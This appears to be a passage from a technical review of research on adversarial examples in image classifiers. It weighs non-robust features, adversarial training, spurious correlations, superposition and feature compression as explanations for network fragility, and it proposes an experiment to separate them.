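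The second network scored 63.3% on the original test images with their true labels, where guessing would give 10%. On a simplified ImageNet with nine broad classes, it scored 87.9%, compared with 96.6% for a network trained on the original data.

With random labels, the attack may also slightly strengthen visible features of the new class, and the network could learn from those. Gabriel Goh measured this leakage and found that it accounts for a small amount of accuracy. In the other dataset, Ilyas and colleagues therefore moved every label to the next class on the list, so that all the cats were labelled "deer". Visible features predict these new labels well, but a network that learns to call cat shapes "deer" will misclassify every cat in the test set, while one that learns the faint "deer" pattern in the attacker's changes will classify real deer correctly.

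The table shows the results for CIFAR-10, together with a control in which the attacked network was itself adversarially trained.

| Network attacked to make the data | Random labels, true test labels | Shifted labels, true test labels | Shifted labels, shifted test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.3% | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 25.2% | 5.8% | 65.5% |

When the attacks targeted the ordinary network, the second network's predictions matched the true labels far more often than the shifted ones, so it had mostly learned from the invisible pattern even though a visible one was available. When the attacks targeted the robust network, the second network learned the shifted labels instead, for example classifying cats as deer. Attacks on a robust network evidently supply few useful non-robust features, as the theory predicts.

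These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that adversarial examples come only from overfitting, because quirks of a training sample should not help a model classify new photographs. They fit better with the explanation that models have too little training data. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that robust training needs more images because it discards the non-robust features, leaving less information in each image. They also accept that some adversarial examples have other causes, and other researchers have challenged their interpretation of the experiments.

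To study transfer, Ilyas and colleagues also trained five architectures on the dataset with shifted labels, which they had made by attacking a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples more often fooled the architectures that scored better on the true test labels. Five architectures is a small sample, but one would expect this pattern if transfer depends on learning the same non-robust features.

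### How adversarial training shifts what a network learns

If non-robust features cause the vulnerability, adversarial training should work by making a network rely on them less. Ilyas and colleagues worked this out for two Gaussian clouds whose noise differs from one direction to another. An ordinary classifier weights each direction by μ/s, where μ is the class average and s the variance of the noise, so it relies heavily on directions with little noise even if the classes are close together there. Robust training, for small ℓ2 budgets, learns the same averages but replaces each variance s by a larger one:

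s/2 + 1/λ + √( s/λ + s²/4 )

The term 1/λ grows with the budget. Suppose 1/λ is 0.1, and two directions have the same μ but variances of 1 and 0.01. The ordinary classifier gives the second direction 100 times the weight of the first. Robust training raises the variances to about 1.19 and 0.137, which reduces the ratio to about 9. This agrees with the conjecture that adversarial training removes the tilt of the boundary along low-variance directions. But in this account the low-variance directions do predict the label, so overfitting does not cause the tilt.

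Li and Li (2025), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, followed the process over time in a small two-layer convolutional network. They model an image as a set of patches. A few patches contain a strong, robust feature of the class, such as a cat's ears, and many others contain a weak, non-robust feature that looks like noise to people. The attacker can replace a weak feature with another class's weak feature, but can only slightly weaken a strong one.

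Let A measure how far the network has learned the robust feature and B how far it has learned the non-robust one. Early in ordinary training, in the main case that Li and Li analyse, they grow at rates proportional to

A² · Σα³ for the robust feature, and B² · Σβ³ for the non-robust feature

Here α and β are the strengths of the two features, and each sum runs over the patches that contain that feature. In a simulation, Li and Li used one robust patch of strength 2 and fifteen non-robust patches of strength 1. The sums are 8 and 15, so B grows faster. Because each rate increases with the square of what the network has already learned, B's lead widens quickly. Once the network classifies the training images with confidence, the loss approaches zero and learning stops while A is still small. Clean accuracy is high, but an attack on the non-robust patches succeeds almost every time.

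Adversarial training starts the same way. The attack follows the network's gradient, which is weak at first, so the attack has little effect. Once B is large, the attack can erase the weak feature completely, and B stops growing. With the simulation's budget of 1.2, at least 40% of the strong feature remains after any attack, so A keeps growing and eventually overtakes B. The change came at around epoch 150. Before that, clean accuracy was perfect and robust accuracy was zero.

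Li and Li then tracked large networks as they trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, using test sets built with the method of Ilyas and colleagues to contain mainly robust or mainly non-robust features. Ordinary training mostly taught the networks to recognise the non-robust sets, and adversarial training shifted them towards the robust ones. This check is partly circular, because the non-robust sets consist of whatever an ordinary network responds to. The theorem also assumes that non-robust features are weaker but more widespread, and it covers only a two-layer network and a one-step attack. But it shows, as the model of Tsipras and colleagues does not, that ordinary training can settle on a fragile classifier because it learns that one faster, even when a classifier with almost perfect clean and robust accuracy exists.

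### Spurious features are a different problem

People also say that a network relies on the wrong features when it recognises cows by the grass around them. This is a separate complaint. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) gives a formal definition, which divides an input into core features x_c and spurious features x_s such that

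P_train(x_c | y) = P_test(x_c | y), but P_train(x_s | y) ≠ P_test(x_s | y)

Core features keep the same relation to the label on new data, while spurious features do not. A feature is therefore spurious because its relation to the label changes with the data, and non-robust because of what an attacker can do within a perturbation budget.

In the Waterbirds dataset, the background is a spurious but robust feature. Researchers made the dataset by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, and in 95% of the training images, landbirds appear over land and waterbirds over water. The background is spurious because a duck in a forest is still a duck, but it is robust because changing each pixel by up to 8/255 does not make a forest that fills most of the picture look like a lake. A feature can also be fragile without being spurious. Suppose a species has fine bars on its feathers that differ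 from the surrounding plumage by only a few brightness steps. The bars are not spurious, because they are part of the bird wherever it appears, but an attacker can erase them within the same limit.

Spurious features do harm even without an attacker. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, cite pneumonia-detection networks that relied on markers specific to one hospital and did badly at others. Researchers call this reliance shortcut learning. One explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of training to pick up simple patterns, such as a large area of blue or green, before more complex ones, such as the shape of a beak.

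According to Moayeri and colleagues, the few researchers who had considered adversarial vulnerability and reliance on spurious features together mostly argued that the vulnerability comes from spurious features. If so, a network that relies less on these features should be harder to attack.

### Remedies for spurious features

Robert Geirhos and colleagues found in 2019 that networks trained on ImageNet tend to go by texture where people go by shape. According to Ilyas and colleagues, Geirhos's group tried to change this by removing the texture information from ImageNet, and the resulting networks handled certain image corruptions better. But corruptions such as noise and blur are not chosen to fool the network, and Goodfellow and colleagues had shown that training against random changes hardly helps against deliberate ones. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that removing texture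 protects against adversarial examples.

Other methods use labels for groups of training images, such as "waterbird over land". Group DRO, which Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) developed in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, minimises the loss of whichever group does worst:

min over θ of max over groups g of E[ L(θ, x, y) | g ]

This resembles the min-max objective of adversarial training, but the maximum runs over groups of real images instead of changes to a single image. Sagawa and colleagues found that the method failed when networks fitted the training data almost perfectly. Every group then had high training accuracy, but the worst group still had low test accuracy, much as in robust overfitting. Strong regularisation made it work.

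Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed a method that takes less computation in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). They retrain only the last layer of an ordinary network, using held-out images that contain every group equally often. This works well because ordinary networks also learn the core features but give them too little weight. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) found that group DRO also succeeds mainly by improving the last layer, since retraining that layer did not further improve the best group DRO networks.

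Later evidence is less favourable to last-layer retraining. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) confirms that it helps the worst group but finds that some spurious correlations remain. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), group DRO generally gave stronger corrections, probably because it can change every layer, but it took longer to train. On one artificial dataset, where the network had misclassified almost all the minority images, group DRO corrected about half of them but lost some accuracy on the majority. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) adds that group labels are hard to obtain, that the rare groups contain too few images to represent their full variety, and that each additional spurious feature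 splits them into even smaller groups.

There is little reason to expect these methods to stop an attacker. The last layer adds up features that the earlier layers compute, and retraining it changes only how much each feature counts. If a core feature, such as the network's detector for beaks, responds to invisible changes in the pixels, giving it more weight could even help the attacker. Group DRO can change the detector, but its objective uses only unaltered images, so it doesn't reward resistance to attack. Researchers judge both methods by accuracy on the worst group, which involves no attacker, so good results are not evidence of adversarial robustness.

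### Adversarial training and backgrounds

Moayeri and colleagues approached the question from the other side and asked what adversarial training does to a network's use of spurious features. They began with linear regression, where the prediction is a weighted sum of core and spurious features and the true answer depends only on the core ones. They proved that the worst-case squared error is

c₂σ² + (c₁σ + ε‖θ‖)²

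Here σ is the typical size of the prediction error without an attack, θ is the list of weights, and c₁ and c₂ are constants of about 0.80 and 0.36. The norm ‖θ‖ is the Euclidean length of the list for ℓ2 attacks and the sum of the absolute values of the weights for ℓ∞ attacks.

If a spurious feature is almost an exact copy of a core feature, a model can put a weight of 1 on the core feature or 0.5 on each and make nearly the same predictions. Splitting the weight reduces the Euclidean length of the weight vector from 1 to 0.71, so training against ℓ2 attacks favours using the spurious feature. In effect, the attacker has to spread a limited perturbation over more features. The sum of absolute weights is 1 either way, so splitting the weight doesn't help against ℓ∞ attacks. But if the spurious feature's scale is three times as large, a weight of one-third on it alone gives nearly the same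 predictions and reduces the sum to 0.33, so training against ℓ∞ attacks also favours the spurious feature.

To test this on photographs, Moayeri and colleagues examined 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, covering two sizes of ResNet, two kinds of attack and five limits on the size of the attack's changes. In one test, they pasted objects onto new backgrounds and measured how much accuracy fell when the background came from a random class instead of the object's own. The drop was larger than for ordinary networks in nine of the ten networks trained against ℓ2 attacks, but in only five of the ten trained against ℓ∞ attacks. For a ResNet-50 trained against the largest ℓ2 changes, the relative drop was 18.9%, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

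On Waterbirds, the networks were kept fixed and only a new last layer was trained. All ten ℓ2 networks and six of the ten ℓ∞ networks had a larger accuracy gap between birds on their usual background and birds on the other background than ordinary networks did. The adversarially trained networks also lost more accuracy on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual settings, than their lower clean accuracy would explain. They lost no more than expected on images with noise or blur, which affect object and background alike. ObjectNet also varies viewpoint and rotation, so backgrounds may not account for the whole effect. The evidence is strong for ℓ2 training. For ℓ∞ training, which most of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard uses, the counts of five and six out of ten are close to what chance would give.

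Moayeri and colleagues also added a spurious feature to CIFAR-10 images by slightly raising one colour channel, so that most images from five of the classes were redder and most from the other five were greener. When the test images had the same tints, networks trained with a stronger link between tint and class were more accurate under attack, and their advantage was up to four times as large as on clean images. They admit that the example is contrived, but the spurious feature made these networks harder to attack.

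The definitions of Ilyas and colleagues help explain this. Adversarial training discourages non-robust features, so the network has to rely more on the remaining robust ones, which can include backgrounds. Removing spurious features and removing non-robust features are therefore different remedies, and they sometimes work against each other. Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that the backgrounds they studied may differ from the imperceptible spurious patterns that others blame for adversarial examples, so those patterns could still do harm.

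Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, looked for conditions that remove the conflict. They used artificial data with one core and one spurious feature. They varied how clearly each feature separates the classes and how often the two agree. Training on ℓ2 perturbations brought no consistent benefit. Training on ℓ∞ perturbations could improve accuracy on test data without the spurious correlation if the features agreed only moderately often in training. If they agreed almost always, accuracy improved only when the core feature separated the classes more clearly than the spurious one.

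The rule of thumb from the linear case suggests why. An ℓ∞ attack subtracts the same ε from each feature's average signal, which reduces weaker signals by a larger proportion. Suppose the core feature has an average signal of 2 and ε is 0.5, so the attack reduces the core signal to 1.5. A spurious feature of strength 2 that agrees with the label 75% of the time has an average signal of 1. The attack reduces it to 0.5, so it falls from a half to a third of the core signal. A spurious feature of strength 3 that agrees 95% of the time has an average signal of 2.7. The attack reduces it to 2.2, so it rises from 1.35 to about 1.47 times the core signal.

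Wang, Pan and Wang used linear classifiers and two-dimensional data in their experiments, because nobody has a good way to measure how clearly a feature separates the classes in real photographs. They report accuracy on unaltered test data but not under attack. A more direct test would be to train networks on the same photographs with group DRO, adversarial training and both combined, then measure each network's worst-group accuracy and its accuracy under an adaptive attack.

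## Do attacks exploit real patterns in the data or faults in the network?

Ilyas and colleagues concluded from their datasets with wrong labels that attacks exploit real patterns in the data. Other researchers have since found adversarial examples that do not rely on such patterns. Some of them think the main fault lies in the network, either in accidents of its particular weights or in how it packs information into limited space.

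The answer affects which remedies can work. If attacks exploit real patterns in the data, then removing those patterns from the images would treat the cause, and so would a training objective that makes the network ignore them. If attacks exploit faults in the network, both remedies may be insufficient. A network trained on ideal images could still be fragile, and a better objective would help only if training could find weights without the faults.

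### Adversarial examples that teach a new network nothing

Preetum Nakkiran replied to Ilyas and colleagues in 2019 with a short article, *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too*. He made adversarial examples that fool one network but not others of the same design trained on the same data. His attack pushes the target network towards a wrong label while keeping the average prediction of the other networks on the correct one. When he trained a new network on these images with the wrong labels, it did not learn to classify ordinary images.

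Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10. With standard adversarial examples and random wrong labels, the new network scored 62.0% on the original test images. With Nakkiran's adversarial examples it scored 11.3%, where guessing would give 10%. When they changed each label to the next class instead of a random one, the scores were 33.4% and 7.8%. Some adversarial examples therefore contain almost no useful information about the classes. The experiment doesn't show how often an ordinary attack produces such examples, because Nakkiran's attack was designed to find them.

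In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Ang Li and colleagues found that non-robust features lose their usefulness under other learning methods, such as those that learn from images without labels. If so, how useful these features are depends on the learner as well as on the data. A defender of Ilyas and colleagues can answer that a useful feature only has to correlate with the label, and that a method that never sees labels has little reason to pick up a faint pattern that only helps predict them. That seems right to the extent that the patterns can be real statistics of the data, but a different way of learning might still ignore them.

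### Sorting adversarial examples with an ensemble

Crawford and colleagues wanted to measure how common each kind of adversarial example is. They call one a bug if it fools the network without adding or removing a pattern that predicts the class. Their test relies on earlier findings that networks of the same design, trained from different random starting weights, learn similar decision boundaries. A change to a predictive pattern should therefore affect all of them, while a change that exploits an accident in one network's weights should hardly affect the others.

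For each network they attacked, they trained four more from different random seeds and averaged the four outputs. They then calculated

JS_Δ = JS( average output for the original, average output for the altered image ) / typical JS for the two classes

JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two lists of probabilities are identical. The denominator is the average distance for pairs of ordinary images, one from the original class and one from the attacker's target class. If an attack turns "cat" into "dog", a value near 1 means it changed the ensemble's output about as much as replacing the cat photograph with a dog photograph would, while a value near 0 indicates a bug.

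One test applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to adversarial images. Standard adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time. Of those made with Nakkiran's method, only 3.9% kept the wrong label, and the network classified 85.7% correctly again.

The table shows how the mix changes with attack strength for two ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10. The shares include only successful attacks.

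| Training | Attack strength | Robust accuracy | Share with JS_Δ below 0.01 | Share below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1/255 | 66.5% | 23.1% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary | 3/255 | 3.7% | 14.3% | 39.6% |
| Ordinary | 5/255 | 0.7% | 0.3% | 14.5% |
| Ordinary | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial | 5/255 | 78.8% | 9.0% | 42.8% |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 61.6% | 9.0% | 36.6% |
| Adversarial | 16/255 | 14.2% | 7.5% | 24.5% |
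| Adversarial | 32/255 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 3.5% |

Weak attacks on the ordinary network mostly produce bugs, while strong ones almost never do. Crawford and colleagues infer that bugs often need smaller changes to the input, but gradient-based attacks alter predictive patterns when the budget is large enough. Adversarial training seems to protect against both kinds of attack, since each then needs a much larger budget. Still, more than a third of the successful attacks on the adversarially trained network at a budget of 8/255 are close to bugs.

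The ordinary network could have many bugs despite the 0.2% at 8/255. PGD keeps pushing an image towards the target label until its steps run out, so an image that could have fooled the network through a bug at 1/255 can end up with altered patterns at 8/255. The shares describe the images the attack produced, which may have been changed more than was needed to fool the network. A defence that removed only the non-robust features could leave many bugs behind.

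Crawford and colleagues accept that there is probably no sharp line between the two kinds and that the method would fail where training runs differ a lot. Five networks of the same design may also react alike because the design gives them all the same fault, so their agreement doesn't prove that an attack exploits a real pattern in the data.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation protects against one kind only

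Earlier researchers found that sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which trains a network to tolerate small changes in its weights, gives some robustness to small attacks without lowering clean accuracy. They suggested that SAM, like adversarial training, encourages the network to learn more robust features.

In experiments by Crawford and colleagues, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) removed many bugs, or faults in the network, but left the predictive features as fragile as before. At a perturbation size of 1/255, SAM raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1% and reduced the share of successful attacks below 0.10 from 64.3% to 27.8%. They then measured the smallest change that fools a network by altering predictive patterns, using gradients from an ensemble instead of the attacked network. On CIFAR-10 the average was about 3/255 with or without SAM, but 13/255 with adversarial training.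 The loss also had unusually sharp dips around bugs, which would explain why SAM, which penalises sharpness, works on them.

This is better evidence for two separate weaknesses than the table alone, because one change in training affected only one of them. It also suggests that a partial remedy can still leave a network vulnerable, since robust accuracy at 5/255 was 0.7% both with and without SAM.

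### The robust dataset retested

Crawford and colleagues also rebuilt the robust dataset of Ilyas and colleagues, whose images are made to carry only the features that an adversarially trained network uses. A new network trained on it with standard training reached 84.5% clean accuracy. Under attack at 3/255, its accuracy was 42.2%, compared with 3.7% for standard training on the original images. At 8/255, its accuracy was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network.

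The decline shows that the protection from the dataset ends early as the changes get larger. It does not contradict the original experiment, which used much smaller changes.

Li and colleagues had taken such a gap as a sign that robust features alone cannot make a network robust. Bugs could explain the gap if the dataset did not protect against them. But at 8/255, only 9.6% of successful attacks on the fresh network scored below 0.10, so most altered predictive patterns. Crawford and colleagues therefore used the fresh network to make another dataset by the same procedure. If the network had learned robust features, the new images should have resembled the classes in their labels. Instead, they looked like the unrelated starting images, as images made with an ordinary network do.

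They argue that non-robust features re-emerge during training because robust features contain useful non-robust ones. For example, a robust network might recognise a cat's ear by its outline, but a picture with that outline also has fine detail along the edge, and ordinary training can use either. The dataset limits what information is available, but the network still determines which features it computes from that information.

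All these results come from a targeted PGD attack with 100 steps. A stronger attack, such as AutoAttack, would probably lower the 61.6%, but it is very unlikely to close a gap of nearly 60 points. The shares of the two kinds are less certain, since another attack might produce a different mix.

### Fragile networks with no pattern to exploit

Some networks are vulnerable even though their training data contain no real pattern. Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, found that the error an attack causes grows as a power of the size of the change to the input. This held for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, as well as for random data and for networks trained on randomly shuffled labels. Shuffled labels have no real relationship to the images, so attacks on those networks cannot be exploiting one. They attributed the vulnerability to uncertainty in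 the networks' predictions.

Even an untrained network can be vulnerable to small changes in its input. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, 2020) analysed extremely wide networks with random weights. The smallest change that alters such a network's answer is of the order of 1/√n of the input's size, where n is the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 image, 1/√n is about 1.8%.

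These results show that an adversarial example doesn't always need a non-robust feature in the data. They are weaker evidence about why accurate networks fail, because an accurate network can have the same general sensitivity and still fail mostly for other reasons.

### Superposition, with a worked example

One proposed fault concerns how networks store features. Researchers often treat a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. A layer with 512 numbers has room for 512 directions at right angles to one another, but networks appear to represent many more features than that. A ResNet-18 for ImageNet, for instance, computes scores for 1,000 classes from 512 numbers. Researchers call this superposition. It works fairly well on ordinary inputs because few features are active at once. But the directions cannot all be at right angles, so each active feature disturbs the readings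 of others. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, of length 1, the reading of feature j is

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ), summed over all other features i

The sum is the interference. Suppose a network has to tell five classes apart using only two dimensions, so it spaces their directions 72° apart around a circle. The dot product vⱼ·vᵢ of two classes' directions is then 0.31 for neighbouring classes and −0.81 for the others. Each input gives an amount of evidence for every class, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. The attacker may change each amount by up to 0.1 and wants the network to mistake class A for class B.

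| Class | Evidence before | Evidence after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.35 | −0.06 |
| D | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| E | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.02 | −0.31 |

A still has the most evidence, so it is still the correct answer, but the network now answers B. The attacker gained most by changing the evidence for C and E, which should not affect the choice between A and B. Changing the evidence for either by 0.1 moves the gap between the scores of A and B by 0.11, while the same change to the evidence for A or B moves it by 0.07. If the network had five dimensions, each class could have its own, and its score would equal its evidence. A would then win by 0.5 to 0.4, and the attacker could make B win only by giving it more evidence than A, which would change the correct answer.

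### Superposition in toy models

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on a task of this type. They calculated the best possible attack from the learned directions and compared it with the attack PGD found. The cosine similarity between the two was between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions give about 0. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempts produced an adversarial example. Robust accuracy fell steadily as they added classes without adding dimensions. In this task, the vulnerability therefore comes from the network's compression.

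They also used the toy model to study transfer, which many people take as evidence that attacks exploit real patterns in the data. They trained networks from different random seeds on three kinds of data and tested each network's adversarial examples on the others. When the evidence for different classes varied independently, the networks arranged their directions differently and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the evidence came in linked pairs, 33% transferred. When correlations ran through all the classes, the networks arrived at nearly the same arrangement, apart from rotation, and 98% transferred. Rotation makes no difference because it leaves every product vⱼ·vᵢ unchanged.

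Attacks can therefore transfer between networks even when the data contain no fragile pattern that predicts the label. Correlations in the data determine how a network arranges its features, but the weakness is in the arrangement. Shared interference could also supply the explanation missing from the ensemble test of Crawford and colleagues. If networks trained on the same photographs share interference, the test's measure would count an attack on it as a change to the data's features.

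Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested cause and effect between superposition and vulnerability in both directions. Their toy networks had to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Gorton and Lewis controlled superposition by varying how often each feature was present, because networks pack in more features when each is rare. Vulnerability rose with superposition across 30 networks, apart from a dip where the networks stored features in opposite pairs. Changing how often features appeared could have affected robustness by itself, but Gorton and Lewis argue that rarer features should make attacks harder, the opposite of what they saw.

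They then trained the toy networks adversarially. For the same data, the networks were more robust and stored fewer features per dimension than without adversarial training. In the networks they compared in detail, average interference was about twice as high without adversarial training. Some adversarially trained networks were more robust than their amount of superposition would predict, which suggests that how the features are arranged matters too.

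### Superposition in real networks

Nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in a real image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis varied robustness instead and looked for an effect on superposition. They compared ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet to resist ℓ2 attacks of different sizes. They estimated superposition indirectly with sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of active features. The autoencoders rebuilt the activations of more robust networks more accurately, as expected if those networks had less superposition. Images altered by PGD also activated 2.8 times as many autoencoder features in the last stage as clean images did.

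Gorton and Lewis say they have no explanation for the better reconstruction other than a drop in superposition. But superposition could fall as a by-product of robustness without having caused the vulnerability. If non-robust features are the cause, a network that becomes robust stops using thousands of fragile patterns, so it has fewer features to store.

Stevinson and colleagues tested whether the overlap between class directions in the last layer of a vision transformer predicts the side effects of an attack. For example, an attack that changed a prediction from "truck" to "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". The correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the layer before the ten CIFAR-10 scores had two dimensions, but 0.16 when it had ten. The network with the two-dimensional layer was also much less accurate, at 58.7% compared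 with 89.3%, though they report that ResNet-50 networks showed the same trend in interference with less loss of accuracy.

Without a narrow layer, the correlation was 0.14 under light weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights. It rose to 0.79 under heavy weight decay, which made the network use only about six dimensions. Overlap between the class directions therefore explains little about attacks on a lightly regularised CIFAR-10 network. Features in earlier layers may still interfere, but they would have to be found before their interference could be measured. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary, and only the toy models cleanly establish that it is sufficient.

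The structure that makes a network easy to compress may also limit how much a better training objective can help. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey et al., 2026) reports that this structure is linked to weaknesses that persisted under adversarial training.

### Feature compression and the 1/√d bound

Gao, Lu and colleagues use "compression" in another sense in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* (2024; appeared at ICLR 2026). They argue that a network is fragile because it uses only a small part of the difference between the classes. The idea goes back to *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers* (2019), which pointed out that a digit classifier reduces 784 pixel values to ten scores.

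In their clearest example, an input x consists of d numbers and

x = Az

Here z is a list of d signs, each +1 or −1, and A is a fixed d×d matrix of random Gaussian numbers. Each sign adds or subtracts one column of A. The last sign is the label, and the others vary freely. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Changing the label while keeping the other signs moves x by twice the last column, which has a length of about √d. Other combinations of signs can bring the classes somewhat closer, but the gap between them still grows as √d.
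2. The best classifier looks for the nearest valid input, so fooling it takes a change on the order of √d.
3. A linear network that gives exactly +1 for one class and −1 for the other must ignore the first d − 1 columns. Only one direction is at right angles to all of them.
4. The part of the last column that lies in this direction has a length of about 1, however large d is. An attacker only has to cancel that part.

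The network's robustness is therefore only about 1/√d of the best possible, or about 1/55 for a CIFAR-10 image, where d = 3,072. The same ratio appeared in the comparison of random and deliberate changes to a linear classifier, a gap that Fawzi and Fawzi (2015) proved in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*. Gao and colleagues instead compare the worst case for a network with the worst case for the best classifier. They argue that almost every classifier handles random noise better than deliberate changes, and that this difference therefore cannot explain why neural networks are so fragile.

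They trained linear networks on this task with d = 12. In 18 of the 20 runs that fitted the data perfectly, the network used nearly the predicted direction. The change needed to fool it averaged 0.36 of the length of the last column, close to the theoretical 0.33.

If they are right, a non-robust feature may just be the part of a robust feature that the network uses. In the example, the whole last column is a robust feature, and deleting that small part from the data would remove information that a robust classifier needs. The geometry resembles boundary tilting, except that here the boundary tilts because the network must ignore the other columns, not because it overfits.

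The proof is sound for this narrow case. Most of the theorems concern linear networks and Gaussian data, and a linear network has no other direction available. To get the same ratio for nonlinear networks, Gao and colleagues model the gradients as random directions, although training could align them with the difference between classes. They also report that the theory matches ImageNet networks, but the theorems don't establish that feature compression is "the root cause". A student abstract by the same team has the more careful title *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility*.

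### Does high dimension make vulnerability unavoidable?

Some theorists go further and argue that no classifier can be robust in a high-dimensional space. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, examine a theorem of this kind by Ali Shafahi and colleagues. Scale every input value to lie between 0 and 1, so that all possible images form a cube. Take any classifier and any class to which it assigns less than half of the cube. For a random image of that class, the probability that the classifier is already wrong, or that some change of ℓ2 size ε fools it, is at least

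1 − U·e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

U is the highest density the class reaches anywhere in the cube. If the images were spread evenly, U would be 1, and a change of size 1 would fool any classifier on at least 99.3% of them. This is due to concentration of measure in high-dimensional space. If a region fills half of the cube, almost every point outside it is very close to it. A colour picture of 224×224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a change of size 1 spread evenly over them alters each by less than one brightness step.

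Photographs are not spread evenly through the cube, though. Nearly every point in it looks like noise, so real classes occupy tiny volumes and U is enormous. Pal, Sulam and Vidal proved in 2023 that robust classifiers can exist if the classes are confined tightly enough and lie far enough apart. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated this confinement by fitting a box around the images of each class and writing the box's volume as e^(−λn), where n is the number of input values. For photographs of vegetable seeds, λ averaged 0.80 at 32×32 pixels and 2.91 at 96×96. Even at 0.80, the theorem applies only once the typical change per value reaches about half the full brightness range. The volumes are rough because the researchers had to add many flipped, cropped and compressed copies of the images to fit the boxes, but λ would have to be below about 0.003 for the theorem to apply to changes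 of 8/255.

The theorem fails, but higher dimension may still make networks more vulnerable, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks on three image collections, each at four resolutions, using four architectures with and without defences. They measured the smallest change that fooled a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table gives the size of this change for the most robust network at the lowest and highest resolution, converted from their mean squared errors.

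| Images | Brightness steps per value, 64×64 | Same, 400×400 | Total ℓ2 size, 64×64 | Same, 400×400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 6.6 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 4.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| AI-generated pictures, by generator | 2.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

Attacks on larger pictures needed a smaller change per value, so they were harder to see. The total size of the change rose, but more slowly than the distance between two pictures, which grows by a factor of about 6.25 over this range of sizes. Relative to that distance, robustness fell by a factor of 2.4 to 4.8, less than the 6.25 that a strict 1/√d rule would predict.

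The experiment does not isolate dimension, because a larger photograph also contains more fine detail, which gives a network more patterns to use. The effect was strongest when networks had to identify which AI generator made a picture, a task that depends on faint traces. When Tanay and Griffin enlarged handwritten digits, which adds pixels but little detail, attacks on a linear classifier became no harder to see. These results suggest that extra detail may matter more than the number of dimensions, but the two experiments used very different classifiers. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether geometry, data or network design is responsible.

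### An experiment that would separate the accounts

A better test would change the data and the network separately. Researchers could build artificial images in which they know every pattern that predicts the class. One version would include weak patterns that a small change can reverse, and the other would contain the same patterns assigned at random, so that they no longer predict anything. On each version they would train a narrow network and one with enough dimensions in every layer for each feature to have its own direction. All four networks would use ordinary training and reach similar clean accuracy, and each would face AutoAttack and an adaptive attack. The accounts predict different results:

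| Main cause | Patterns randomised, narrow network | Patterns kept, wide network | Patterns randomised, wide network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-robust features | Robust | Fragile | Robust |
| Superposition | Fragile | Robust | Robust |
| Feature compression | Fragile | Fragile | Fragile |
| High dimension | Fragile | Fragile | Fragile |

Two further tests would distinguish feature compression from high dimension as the cause of vulnerability. Since the researchers know how they made the images, they can build the best possible classifier and attack it. If it is robust, high dimension alone does not make vulnerability unavoidable. They can also measure, for the trained networks, the angle between the gradient and the direction from an image to the nearest image of another class. If feature compression is the cause, this angle should be wide in fragile networks, and training a network to narrow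 the angle should make the network robust.

Crawford and colleagues' findings with SAM suggest that a mixed result is likely. Comparing the four networks would then show how much each cause contributes. The researchers could also train new networks on the adversarial examples with their wrong labels, as Ilyas and Nakkiran did. A new network should learn little about the classes from examples that come from the networks trained on randomised patterns, even if those examples transfer well. Repeating the experiment on photographs would require a way to control superposition in a full-sized network without changing what else it learns.

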